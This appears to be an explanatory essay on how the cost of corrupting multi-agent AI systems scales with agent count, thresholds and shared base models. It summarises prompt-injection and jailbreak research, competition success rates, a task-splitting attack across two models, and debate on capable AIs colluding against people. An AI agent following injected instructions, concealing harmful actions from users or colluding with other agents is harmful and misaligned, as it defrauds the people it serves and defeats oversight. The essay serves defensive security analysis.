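# The cost of corrupting many AI agents: how it scales and what the scaling arguments assume

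## What is the argument that many agents cost more to corrupt than one?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that together produce one outcome, such as a payment, a medical opinion or a change to a company's servers. Each agent takes actions and has some influence on the result. Developers mostly build such groups because they get more work done, but there is also a security argument for them. An attacker can control a single agent's decision by corrupting one program, but has to corrupt many to control a group's decision. Corrupting each one requires money, time or risk, so on this view a large group costs more to attack than a small one.

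Take a company that lets nine agents vote on outgoing payments. An invoice arrives, each agent compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's bank details, and the money goes out if at least five approve. A fraudster with a false invoice might manage to fool one agent, but one vote achieves nothing. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each agent has its own protection, which an attacker must overcome to control that agent.
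2. The attack succeeds only if the attacker controls at least k of the n agents. Here n is nine and k is five.
3. Overcoming any one protection costs about c, however many others the attacker has already overcome.
4. So a successful attack costs about k times c, and if k grows with n, the cost grows with n too.

If c is $1,000, the fraud costs $1,000 against a lone agent, $5,000 against nine, and $50,000 against ninety-nine that decide by majority.

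To corrupt an agent is to make it act for the attacker, whether by deception, intrusion, altered training or payment. A protection is anything that makes this harder, such as the agent's training, a filter on what it reads, a secret key, or a deposit that its owner would lose. Most current agents run on a large language model, called their base model, and many agents may share the same one. Such agents are open to prompt injection, in which the agent reads a document or web page and follows instructions that an attacker has planted there. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that pay invoices. A realistic injection fooled four of the five current models tested, and an agent with no further safeguard then made the fraudulent payment in most attacks. Attackers can also supply a malicious agent to a system that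 accepts outside ones, or break into the computer on which an honest agent runs (*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, 2026).

The cost depends more directly on the threshold k than on the number of agents n. A company that goes from nine agents to ninety-nine but still pays on any five approvals gains nothing, and it gives the fraudster more chances to find five weak agents. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) prove a related result for AI reviewers that vote on changes to computer infrastructure. If the number of required approvals stays fixed, adding reviewers never raises the number of separate faults needed to affect enough reviewers to decide the vote.

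The threshold also depends on what the attacker wants. If the company requires approval from seven of nine agents, an attacker must corrupt seven to force a false payment through, but only three to block a legitimate one. If all nine must approve, the attacker needs nine to force a payment and one to block it. Pandey and colleagues find the same trade-off among sources of evidence. If an agent acts only when nine independent sources all agree, it never acts on a wrong value as long as one source is uncorrupted, but a single corrupted source can stall it. A rule that must still return the right value under attack can tolerate at most four corrupted sources.

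*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports a direct test of a threshold, in a system where an agent relies on a remembered value only if enough trusted parties vouch for it. When two parties had to vouch, an attacker who controlled one never succeeded, and an attacker who controlled two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three parties reduced that rate to zero. These results support step 2, but the experimenters gave the attacker control of the parties, so the test doesn't measure how hard each one is to corrupt. When two parties depended on one upstream provider, compromising that provider worked as well as compromising two separate parties, unless the system recognised the link and counted the pair as one.

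### Three meanings of independence

Steps 1 and 3 assume that the agents are independent. People use that word for at least three properties:

- Cost independence: corrupting one agent leaves the cost of corrupting any other unchanged. Step 3 needs this one.
- Failure independence: the chance that one agent fails is the same whether or not another has failed.
- Separate ownership: different people or organisations control the agents.

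A system can have failure independence without cost independence. Suppose nine servers run the same software but have disks that wear out at random, so a crash on one doesn't help an engineer predict a crash on another. An attacker who has paid to find a security hole in the software for one server can use it on the other eight at almost no extra cost.

Conversely, agents' failures can be linked even when corrupting one agent doesn't make it easier to corrupt the next. If nine agents with different base models and different secret keys run in one building, a power cut stops them all at once, but stealing one agent's key doesn't help a thief steal another's.

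Knowing who owns the agents settles neither question. Nine firms might each own one of the voting agents but all rent the same base model. One flaw can then make all nine approve the same bad invoice, and one injected text may work on each of them. Or a single bank might own nine agents, build them on unrelated models and guard them with separate keys. Breaking into one then gives an outsider no help with the next, although the bank itself can redirect all nine with one order. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of AI agents in which every agent traces back to a responsible human, and it relies on most of those owners being reasonable. This accountability gives owners a reason to keep their agents honest, but it does not make the agents' technical protections different from one another.

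So the number that matters to an attacker is the number of distinct protections, meaning those that each need a separate attack. It may be far smaller than the number of agents. Pandey and colleagues compute a similar number for evidence, the fewest separately controlled sources that an attacker must corrupt to erase a fact. A national sanctions list that copies a United Nations listing adds nothing to that count, since corrupting the UN listing removes both. In a voting example from He and Yu, a panel of five reviewers needs three approvals, and three of the reviewers read the same stale monitoring data, so a single fault can produce all the approvals needed.

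### The origin in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers first used voting among redundant machines to guard against accidents. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, which flew with four flight-control computers that ran in step and outvoted any one that disagreed, and a fifth as backup.

A harder version of the problem doesn't assume that broken machines fail in an orderly way. Computer scientists call a party Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different parties. The classical result, from the early 1980s, is that n parties who must reach agreement can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, which means fewer than a third can be Byzantine.

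The one-third limit comes from a counting argument. The f bad parties may stay silent, so the others must be able to decide with n − f votes. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were bad, they could back one decision in one group and the opposite decision in the other, leaving honest parties in disagreement. The overlap must therefore be larger than f, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

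Nine agents that settle a payment among themselves can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members, and a third breaks the guarantee. The company in the example does better because a trusted counter takes one vote from each agent, so a wrong majority requires five agents. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) states formally that once more than half of the agents reliably give the same wrong answer, a majority vote returns that answer however well the rest have reasoned.

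The one-third result assumes a limit on f, the number of corrupted parties, and doesn't address how hard it is to corrupt them. If one flaw gives an attacker all nine agents, then f is nine, the condition fails, and the theorem is still true but doesn't help the company. Current work on AI agents often makes the same kind of assumption. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a defence in which some agents audit the work of others, assumes that the attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* assumes that the attacker controls one or more agents, which can collude, to estimate an upper bound on the threat. These assumptions are sensible for testing a protocol, but neither paper estimates how hard it would be to gain control of those agents.

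Researchers on intrusion tolerance, the field that adapted these methods to deliberate attacks, noticed the problem early. In *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) accept that independence is quite reasonable to assume for accidents, which are rare in good components. For attacks, they call it a strong assumption that had already been repeatedly questioned. An intruder may attack several components together, and an attack that works on one of several identical copies works on all of them. Their remedy is diversity, meaning different software, different sites and different administrators, because intruders often get in by deceiving staff. Even diversity may not be enough, since a disputed study they mention found some correlation among the bugs in programs that separate teams had written to the same specification. deVadoss and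 Artzt apply the remedy to AI, calling for isolated modules with different architectures, training data and vendors.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that corruption can spread from agent to agent during operation, while the classical model assumes that the number of bad parties is fixed and known. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such agents at all. That seems too strong, since a Byzantine party may behave in any way, including randomly, and agreement protocols remain sound as long as fewer than a third of the parties are bad. But when corruption can spread, there is no assurance that the share of bad parties will stay below a third.

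### Who applies the argument to AI

Several writers now rest some of their hopes for AI safety on numbers. Few of them say what corruption would cost.

The loosest version of the argument is that power should be fragmented. Its supporters hold that a civilisation in which no small group controls much is hard to dominate or destroy, much as an organism survives the death of any one cell. Some want a society of AIs to police its own members. This implies that seizing many small centres of power costs more than seizing one large one, but supporters give no estimate of either cost. They also admit that an AI can easily copy itself, which makes examples from human society a poor fit.

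Eric Drexler makes a more specific proposal in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler responds to the fear that highly capable AI systems would all collude against people by arguing that designers can choose conditions that make collusion fragile. They can use many systems with different knowledge and opposed tasks, little communication between them, and few repeated dealings. They can also arrange for collusion to fail unless every system takes part, so that a single honest critic can spoil it. In the cost argument, this last condition sets k equal to n. The nine-agent vote does not meet it, since four honest agents there cannot stop the payment. Drexler claims that collusion tends to become harder as the systems become more numerous and more diverse. This claim is about systems that might choose to conspire, so it implies, but does not state, that the cost to an outside attacker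 rises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, considers this wishful thinking. If twenty systems far smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he argues, it takes some hubris to expect that people can arrange the betrayal. Each system could predict how the others will reason and cooperate if enough of them seem likely to do the same. Their goals would not have to match, as long as they were not exactly opposed. Drexler replied that the proposal needs only some arrangements that resist collusion, so dismissing it would require showing that every arrangement fails. Yudkowsky grants that such a set of systems could exist in principle but doubts that present training methods can find it.

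If Yudkowsky is right, the cost argument fails for very capable systems, because the same reasoning persuades all of them, so the twentieth is no harder to persuade than the first. His objection is weaker for less capable agents, which he accepts might well fail to cooperate. Drexler accepts that for some purposes several copies of one system must count as a single source of information. There is little evidence to settle the question. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) found very few investigations of how robust safety schemes of this kind are.

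In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of narrower agents. They propose a controlled market for such agents with four layers of defence: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They write that the layers would be robust enough together if their failure modes are "largely uncorrelated". This condition is failure independence between layers, which may hold even where the agents' failures are correlated. They also note that the agents may be copies of one base model, and list this among the advantages that help AI agents coordinate. Agents would post a deposit before high-stakes tasks and lose it for malicious conduct, which would put a price on each corruption. The paper does not add up these prices, so it leaves implicit the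 claim that many agents cost more to corrupt than one.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite view in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. They argue that security in these systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker split a forbidden coding task between two language models. The stronger model kept its safeguards and did the difficult parts that looked harmless, while a weaker model without safeguards did the rest. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they produced it 43% of the time. The attacker never had to corrupt the stronger model, so multiplying the number of corruptions by c would have given the wrong cost. They make no claim about how cost scales, but their example counts against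 step 2.

Two sources fall between these positions. Hammond and colleagues think that using many agents creates new openings for attack, but that a well-designed group might be more robust than a single agent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a University of Pennsylvania workshop, suggests that multi-agent systems may resist training-data poisoning better than single systems, but leaves open how the two compare in general.

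*SoK* (2026), a study of the infrastructure for paying AI agents through blockchains, makes the cost claim explicitly. It considers evaluators who decide whether a provider has earned its fee. A lone evaluator with no deposit will approve bad work for a bribe equal to the future business it might lose, which does not rise with the size of the payment. The alternative is a committee drawn at random from evaluators who have each posted a bond. If releasing the payment takes t approvals, the attacker's expected loss grows with t times the bond, and a large enough bond makes the fraud unprofitable. This is k times c, with the threshold t as k and the bond as c. It works because the designers set c themselves and require a separate bond from every evaluator for every job. Resistance to injected text does not come in separate units like these bonds, and nine agents that share a base model may all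 rely on the same resistance.

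## How does total cost grow if the protections are independent?

Suppose that cost independence holds, so that corrupting one agent doesn't change the cost of corrupting any other. Real attackers often spend less than this assumption implies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Cost independence therefore favours the defender, but even when it holds, the total cost doesn't always rise with the number of agents.

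### Adding up the cheapest agents

Some agents usually cost more to corrupt than others. If we number the agents from least to most expensive, with costs c₁ to cₙ, an attacker who needs all n faces a total cost of c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. An attacker who needs any k of them can choose the k cheapest, for a total of c₁ + … + cₖ. If one agent is enough, the total is c₁, however much the others cost to corrupt.

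Security engineers do the same arithmetic with attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. They add the costs when the attacker needs every step, and take the lowest cost when any one step is enough. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a secured door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge, which works at either point, costs $100. Adding the cheapest option for each obstacle gives $110, but this assumes that the intruder would need a new badge for each one. If one badge opens both, the cheapest attack is a single forgery at $100, so adding the costs separately overstates the total.

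If the costs of corrupting the agents that vote on the company's payments are spread evenly at random between $0 and $100, nine agents' costs divide that range into ten gaps, which average $10 each. The cheapest agent therefore costs $10 on average, the next $20, and the fifth $50, so the five cheapest cost $150 together. With ninety-nine agents, the average gap shrinks to $1. The five cheapest then cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = $15, and the fifty that make up a majority cost $1,275.

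| Agents the attacker needs | Expected cost with 9 agents | Expected cost with 99 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | $10 | $1 |
| Any five | $150 | $15 |
| A majority (5 or 50) | $150 | $1,275 |
| All | $450 | $4,950 |

The general formula for the cost in this example is 50 × k(k + 1)/(n + 1) dollars. When k is a fixed share of n, the cost grows roughly in proportion to n, which matches the simple argument. When k is a fixed number, the cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

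The simple argument can overstate the amount even where its direction is right. The average agent in the example costs $50, so multiplying by fifty gives $2,500. That is almost twice the true figure, because the attacker buys from the cheaper half of the group, where the average is about $25. Requiring unanimity, which raises the number of approvals from fifty to ninety-nine, roughly doubles the number of agents an attacker must corrupt to force a payment but nearly quadruples the cost, because the additional agents are the most expensive. However, blocking a payment under that rule costs only $1 on average.

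With the threshold fixed at five agents, the fall from $150 to $15 depends on two assumptions. The first is that some agents cost almost nothing to corrupt. If costs ranged from $40 to $100 instead, corrupting five of nine agents would cost $290, corrupting five of ninety-nine would cost $209, and the total could never drop below $200. A minimum safety standard for every agent, like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose for their market, would create such a floor. The second assumption is that the attacker can tell which agents are cheap to corrupt. At the original costs, an attacker who has to choose five blindly pays $250 on average, whether the group has nine members or ninety-nine.

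The case where one agent is enough has a counterpart in probabilities. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) considers agents that may exceed their approved limits without any attacker. If each of N agents does so with probability F, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. With F at 1%, that is 8.6% for nine agents and 63% for ninety-nine. Bouke warns that agents that never communicate may still be dependent, because they can share a model, an environment or a difficult task. Without independence, the chance for ninety-nine agents could be as low as 1%, if they always exceed their limits together, or as high as 99%, if no two ever do so at the same time.

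### Where the threshold comes from

In a formal vote, the rules set the threshold. In many multi-agent systems, a manager agent combines the others' answers, and the threshold depends on how it combines them. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* tested combining rules with groups of ten agents, two of them malicious, on tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Under existing rules, such as having the manager summarise all ten answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. The paper also tested a rule that selects the answer most similar in meaning to a large enough subset of the others. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero under this rule, even when the attacker knew the rule and designed the malicious answers to beat it.

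Corrupting two agents in ten was thus enough under one rule but not under another, although the agents were equally hard to corrupt under both. The mathematical guarantee behind the safer rule extends to four malicious agents in ten, but it weakens as their number rises and assumes that honest agents usually answer correctly. A company could therefore gain more from changing the manager's rule than from adding agents, since ninety-nine answers offer little protection if two well-written ones can sway the summary.

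Other systems have no sharp threshold. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Submodularity-based False Data Injection Attack Scheme in Multi-agent Dynamical Systems*, study agents that settle on a common value by repeatedly adjusting towards their neighbours, as controllers in a power grid might. Each agent has its own cost of corruption, and an attacker with a fixed budget picks the set that pushes the group furthest from its proper state. They find that the more agents the attacker already controls, the less damage each additional one adds. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but an attacker who repeatedly adds the agent that does the most extra damage will provably do nearly as well. Because the first few corrupted agents do the most damage, the cost of corrupting a majority is a poor guide to the cost of doing serious damage.

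Total cost can also grow faster than the number of agents if the designers make each agent in a sequence cost more to corrupt than the one before. In a protocol from *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026), silencing the i-th participant costs i − 1 units. Silencing all n therefore costs n(n − 1)/2 units, which is 36 for nine participants and 4,851 for ninety-nine.

### Why some arguments promise exponential growth

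The calculations so far assume that an attacker who pays the price of corrupting an agent always succeeds. Often the payment buys only a chance of success. On some arguments, each additional agent then multiplies the cost of an attack, while on others it adds a fixed amount. Both can be right, depending on whether the attacker keeps the agents already corrupted when an attempt on another fails.

Suppose each attempt to corrupt an agent succeeds with probability p, independently of all other attempts. Corrupting one agent then takes 1/p attempts on average. If the attacker keeps each success, they can corrupt k agents one at a time, which takes k/p attempts on average. But if all k must be corrupted in the same joint attempt, and a single failure means starting over, the chance of success is pᵏ and the expected number of joint attempts is 1/pᵏ. With p = 0.1 and k = 5, the attacker needs an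 average of 50 attempts in the first case and 100,000 in the second. With k = 10, the averages are 100 and ten billion.

The figure of 100,000 applies when five particular agents must all fail. In a vote, any five of the nine are enough, and there are 126 ways to choose them. The chance that at least five err on the same invoice is about 1 in 1,120, so a fraudster would need about 1,120 invoices rather than 100,000. The number needed still grows extremely fast as agents are added. For fifty of ninety-nine agents, the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10²³.

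This protection disappears if an attempt fools each agent more often than not. With p at 0.6, the fraudster wins a vote of nine agents 73% of the time and a vote of ninety-nine about 98% of the time, so adding agents helps the fraudster. That case is plausible, since most of Pandey and colleagues' attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded. The joint calculation also requires the agents' failures, not just their costs, to be independent. If the agents tend to err on the same invoices, the chance that five err together can be far higher than 1 in 1,120.

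### What the attacker must observe and keep

An attacker can achieve the lower total of k/p only if they can tell when an agent has been corrupted, so they can move on to the next. Each agent must also stay corrupted until the attacker has corrupted the rest, and the attacker must be able to keep trying without being caught or locked out.

A flaw in home routers shows how a designer can lose this benefit by accident. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes routers that protected their settings with an eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the others, so there are ten million possible PINs rather than 100 million. The router's reply to a wrong PIN also revealed whether the first four digits were correct. An intruder could therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 tries, then the three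 unknown digits of the second half in at most 1,000 more. Because the halves could be guessed separately, the numbers of tries added instead of multiplying, and the intruder needed at most 11,000 tries rather than ten million.

Freely available tools could recover a PIN in four to ten hours, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Many routers set no limit on failed attempts. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five failed tries, and found in its own test that a full search would take about 189 hours. The lock slowed intruders, but they still needed at most 11,000 tries. If the routers had concealed which half of the PIN was right, intruders would have needed up to ten million.

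A defender can also regularly undo the attacker's successes. Cryptographers protect long-lived secrets this way, dividing a secret among several holders and regularly replacing every share, so that a thief must steal enough shares between replacements. Suppose a company restores its agents from clean copies every night, and an attacker who needs five of them can make ten attempts a day, each with a 10% chance of success. Without the nightly reset, the attack takes five days on average. With it, the attacker must succeed five times in one day, which has a probability of about 0.16%, so the expected wait is around 610 days. But resets must be frequent relative to the attacker's attempts to help much. An attacker who can make fifty attempts a day has a 57% chance of corrupting five agents before the next reset.

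The payment vote looks like a joint attempt, with the higher cost, because each decision concerns one invoice and an agent that erred yesterday doesn't have to err today. But even if the attacker can't keep control of an agent between votes, they may be able to keep their knowledge of how to fool it. If certain wording fools a particular agent every time, the attacker can search for it privately on a copy of that agent, do the same for the others, and then submit a single invoice. The attackers in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* rehearsed in a similar way, refining their answers over up to fifteen rounds against an imitation of the target system. When they didn't know the honest agents' answers, the combining rule or the manager's model, they still caused a wrong result in 61% of news tasks where the manager summarised the answers. Rehearsal helps less if an agent's response to the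 same text varies randomly between runs, because wording that worked in rehearsal may then fail in the real vote.

The formula k/p also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Figures for one older model, Claude Opus 4.6, do not fit that assumption. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. Some targets must therefore be much more resistant than others, or later attempts must repeat what has already failed. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

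This unevenness matters most when the attacker can't choose which agents to corrupt. Suppose there are five agents, each with an independent 78.6% chance of being corrupted within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, p = 17.8%, corrupting all five would take about 28 attempts on average. But 200 attempts on each agent, or 1,000 in total, would corrupt all five only 30% of the time. If any five of nine such agents are enough, the attacker can give up on the most resistant ones, and the chance of success rises to 97% with at most 1,800 attempts.

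### A worked model with three encrypted channels

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) works through a complete case based on an industrial control system for an electric motor. Three sensors measure the motor's position and send their readings to a controller over three separate cables, and the controller's commands return the same way. Each channel encrypts its messages. The receiving end takes a majority vote, so any two channels that agree control the motor. The keys are built into the hardware and stay the same for years, so an attacker can briefly tap the cables to record some messages, spend months searching for the keys, and then return to inject forged messages.

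They distinguish breaches of secrecy from breaches of integrity. Reading the messages on any one channel breaches secrecy and takes one key. Forging messages on a majority of the three channels, which could cause an accident, breaches integrity and takes two keys if the channels use different ones. In the formulas above, the same three channels have a threshold of one for secrecy and two for integrity.

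Gashi and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of keys tried. Modern encryption has far too many possible keys to try them all, so they assume the attacker has found a weakness that shrinks the search to a manageable set. Let τ be the fraction of that set the attacker can try. If all three channels use the same key, the attacker has a probability τ of finding it and gaining everything.

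If the channels use different keys, the attacker's best strategy is to search for one channel's key until it is found, then use any remaining effort on another channel. Each wrong guess shortens the list for the channel under attack, so switching early wastes progress. The chance of finding one key is still τ. If the attacker finds it, on average half the effort remains for the second key, because the first is equally likely to be found at any point in the search. The chance of finding both is therefore about τ × τ/2, or τ²/2. An attacker who can complete a fifth of the full search has a 20% chance against a shared key but only a 2% chance against two different ones. Splitting the effort equally across the three channels would reduce the chance further, to about τ²/3.

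Different keys thus make forgery harder without making eavesdropping easier. An eavesdropper with a limited number of guesses gains nothing by spreading them across three channels instead of using them all on one. Gashi and colleagues note that this may surprise designers, who expect every extra channel to reduce secrecy.

Gashi and colleagues also calculate how much more effort an attacker needs to keep the same chance of success. An effort of τ against one key becomes √(2τ) against two. A second key multiplies the work by just over three for a 20% chance and by about ten for a 2% chance, but only by two for certainty. It at most doubles the work for any attacker with a better-than-even chance against one key. Requiring five keys instead of one multiplies the effort by almost ten for a 20% chance and by five for certainty. Different keys therefore do most to stop attackers who would settle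 for a small chance, and the researchers expect such attackers to go after valuable targets.

In the model, the attacker keeps every key it finds, so the average effort needed to find m keys is m times the effort for one. But for an attacker with a small fixed budget, the chance of finding all m keys is about τᵐ/m!, where τ is the budget as a fraction of the full search for one key. This chance shrinks faster than exponentially as m grows. With a tenth of the full search, it is 10% for one key, 0.5% for two and roughly 1 in 12 million for five. Security may therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents when measured by such an attacker's chance of success, even though the average cost to an attacker who can keep searching grows only linearly.

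Gashi and colleagues then consider flaws so serious that key length doesn't matter, such as a back door planted in the encryption hardware during manufacture. The designers can buy one version of the hardware for all three channels or buy different versions from different makers. Let q be the chance that a given version has a flaw known to the attacker. With one version, the chance of a breach is q for both secrecy and integrity. With three versions from a large market, the chance of a secrecy breach, which requires at least one flawed version, is 1 − (1 − q)³, and the chance of an integrity breach, which requires at least two, is 3q² − 2q³. If q is 20%, using three versions raises the risk to secrecy from 20% to 48.8% but lowers the risk to integrity to 10.4%. Buying two versions is the worst choice, because the risk to secrecy rises to 36% and the risk to integrity stays at 20%, since two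 of the three channels still use the same version.

The contrast can be starker in a small market. If exactly one of five available versions is flawed, using three different versions makes forgery through that flaw impossible, but there is a 60% chance that the flawed version is among the three and exposes the messages. Gashi and colleagues calculate that when flawed versions are rare, diversity is worthwhile if a breach of integrity would do more than twice the harm of a breach of secrecy. If three of seven versions are flawed, it must do more than eight times the harm. If half or more are flawed, diversity is never worthwhile. They conclude that diversity is usually worth having in control systems of this kind, where forged commands can cause accidents.

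If a company's nine payment agents can all read the suppliers' bank details, using a different base model for each may make a false payment harder to force through, but a thief who only wants the details can target the weakest agent. Giving each agent only the information it needs would reduce that risk.

Gashi and colleagues can assume that the keys are independent because the designers choose each one at random. They call unjustified assumptions of independence "the Achilles's heel of many probabilistic analyses" of redundancy. They note that their formulas leave out the case where the first key an attacker finds contains information that makes the next one easier to find.

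## How much does the second agent cost once the first has been corrupted?

Suppose a fraudster wants to corrupt 1,000 agents that all run on the same base model. Finding a text whose instructions the model will follow may take days of work, but sending that text to each agent costs almost nothing. If the attacker pays F once for each distinct protection to find an attack, and m once for each agent to deliver it, then corrupting n agents with d distinct protections costs dF + nm.

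If F is $10,000 and m is $1, the first agent costs $10,001 and a second agent with the same protection costs $1. All 1,000 cost $11,000. If the agents have five different protections between them, the total is $51,000, and if every agent has its own, it is about $10 million. The cost always rises with the number of agents, as the simple argument predicts, but when they share one protection, doubling the group to 2,000 adds only $1,000.

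An attacker who needs to corrupt only a majority of the 1,000 agents pays less. If each of the five protections covers 200 agents, the attacker can corrupt 501 with three searches, for about $30,500. If 600 of the agents run on one base model, one search is enough, however varied the other 400 are.

An attack found on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer, so an attacker may not need a separate search for each protection, as assumed so far. Suppose the first attack works on each of the other four protections with probability 0.5. On average, two of the four still need their own search, so the attacker makes three searches and pays $31,000 instead of $51,000. If each later attack also has an even chance against each remaining protection, the average falls to about 2.4 searches. The saving grows with the number of protections, because each search then roughly halves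 the number left. With 1,000 protections, the attacker would need only about ten searches, costing around $100,000 instead of $10 million.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a similar distinction between attacks on internet users. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a non-scalable one takes effort for each victim. Phishing emails are scalable. An attacker who already has the infrastructure pays negligibly more to send ten million than five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk.

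In the later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley defines an attack as scalable if reaching twice as many targets costs far less than twice as much. An attack on agents that share one protection fits this definition as long as the search costs much more than all the deliveries combined. In the example above, the two costs are equal at 10,000 agents. Herley adds that scalable attacks are a minority of attack types, since any step an attacker can't fully automate makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of targets. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous, because one that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals.

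In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley turned this into an argument that favours defenders. Someone who attacks a whole population faces the sum of its members' efforts and must make a profit on average, whereas security analysts often assume that an attacker will exploit the weakest point of any target. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so many careless people never suffer for their carelessness.

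Both points are correct, but they apply to different attacks. The sum of efforts matters when each target requires its own research, which makes m large, or its own search, which brings d close to n. This is the case for the million dog owners and for nine payment agents with unrelated protections. The sum matters little when one text works on every target, as when people all open the same email or nine agents share a base model.

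A vote also differs from mass crime in how the attacker gets paid. A phisher earns something from each victim and can skip the expensive ones. A fraudster who needs a majority of nine payment agents earns nothing from corrupting four, but gets the whole payment after corrupting a fifth. If each agent costs $10,000 to corrupt, the fraudster spends $50,000 to get a $1 million invoice approved. The total cost of corrupting a majority deters this fraudster only if it exceeds the value of the payment, and a company may let its agents approve very large payments.

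Language models also make it cheaper to tailor an attack to each target. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions in copies of six popular websites and counted how often web-browsing agents followed them. They then changed at most a fifth of the wording to refer to the user's actual task. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar site and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery site. They note that the sample was small. Still, a language model could make such changes for thousands of targets, so tailoring that would once have made an attack non-scalable may now add only cents to m.

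### What it costs to find an attack

The most detailed estimates of F are for jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak for four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

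Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. They assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of combinations tried before one succeeds, times the number of attempts per combination. The estimate also allows for successful combinations that are near-copies of one another. In July 2026 it was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculate with 95% confidence that if one exists in a given area, an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

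F also depends on what the attacker wants from the model. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak for chemical weapons cost about $102, but the search found none for biological weapons. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. A developer's heavy spending on biological safeguards is therefore weak evidence of how easily a false invoice would fool the same model. These figures also don't apply directly to prompt injection, where the attacker usually can't see the agent's replies and must get it to take a particular action.

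F, measured in working time, has been rising for the best-defended models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that for certain kinds of request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

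The largest counts of attempts against agents come from two public competitions that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which lasted a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents using 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29.

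*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which had a harder goal. Participants had to plant text in an email, file or web page that made the agent take a harmful action, and they usually also had to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. About one attempt in 12 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

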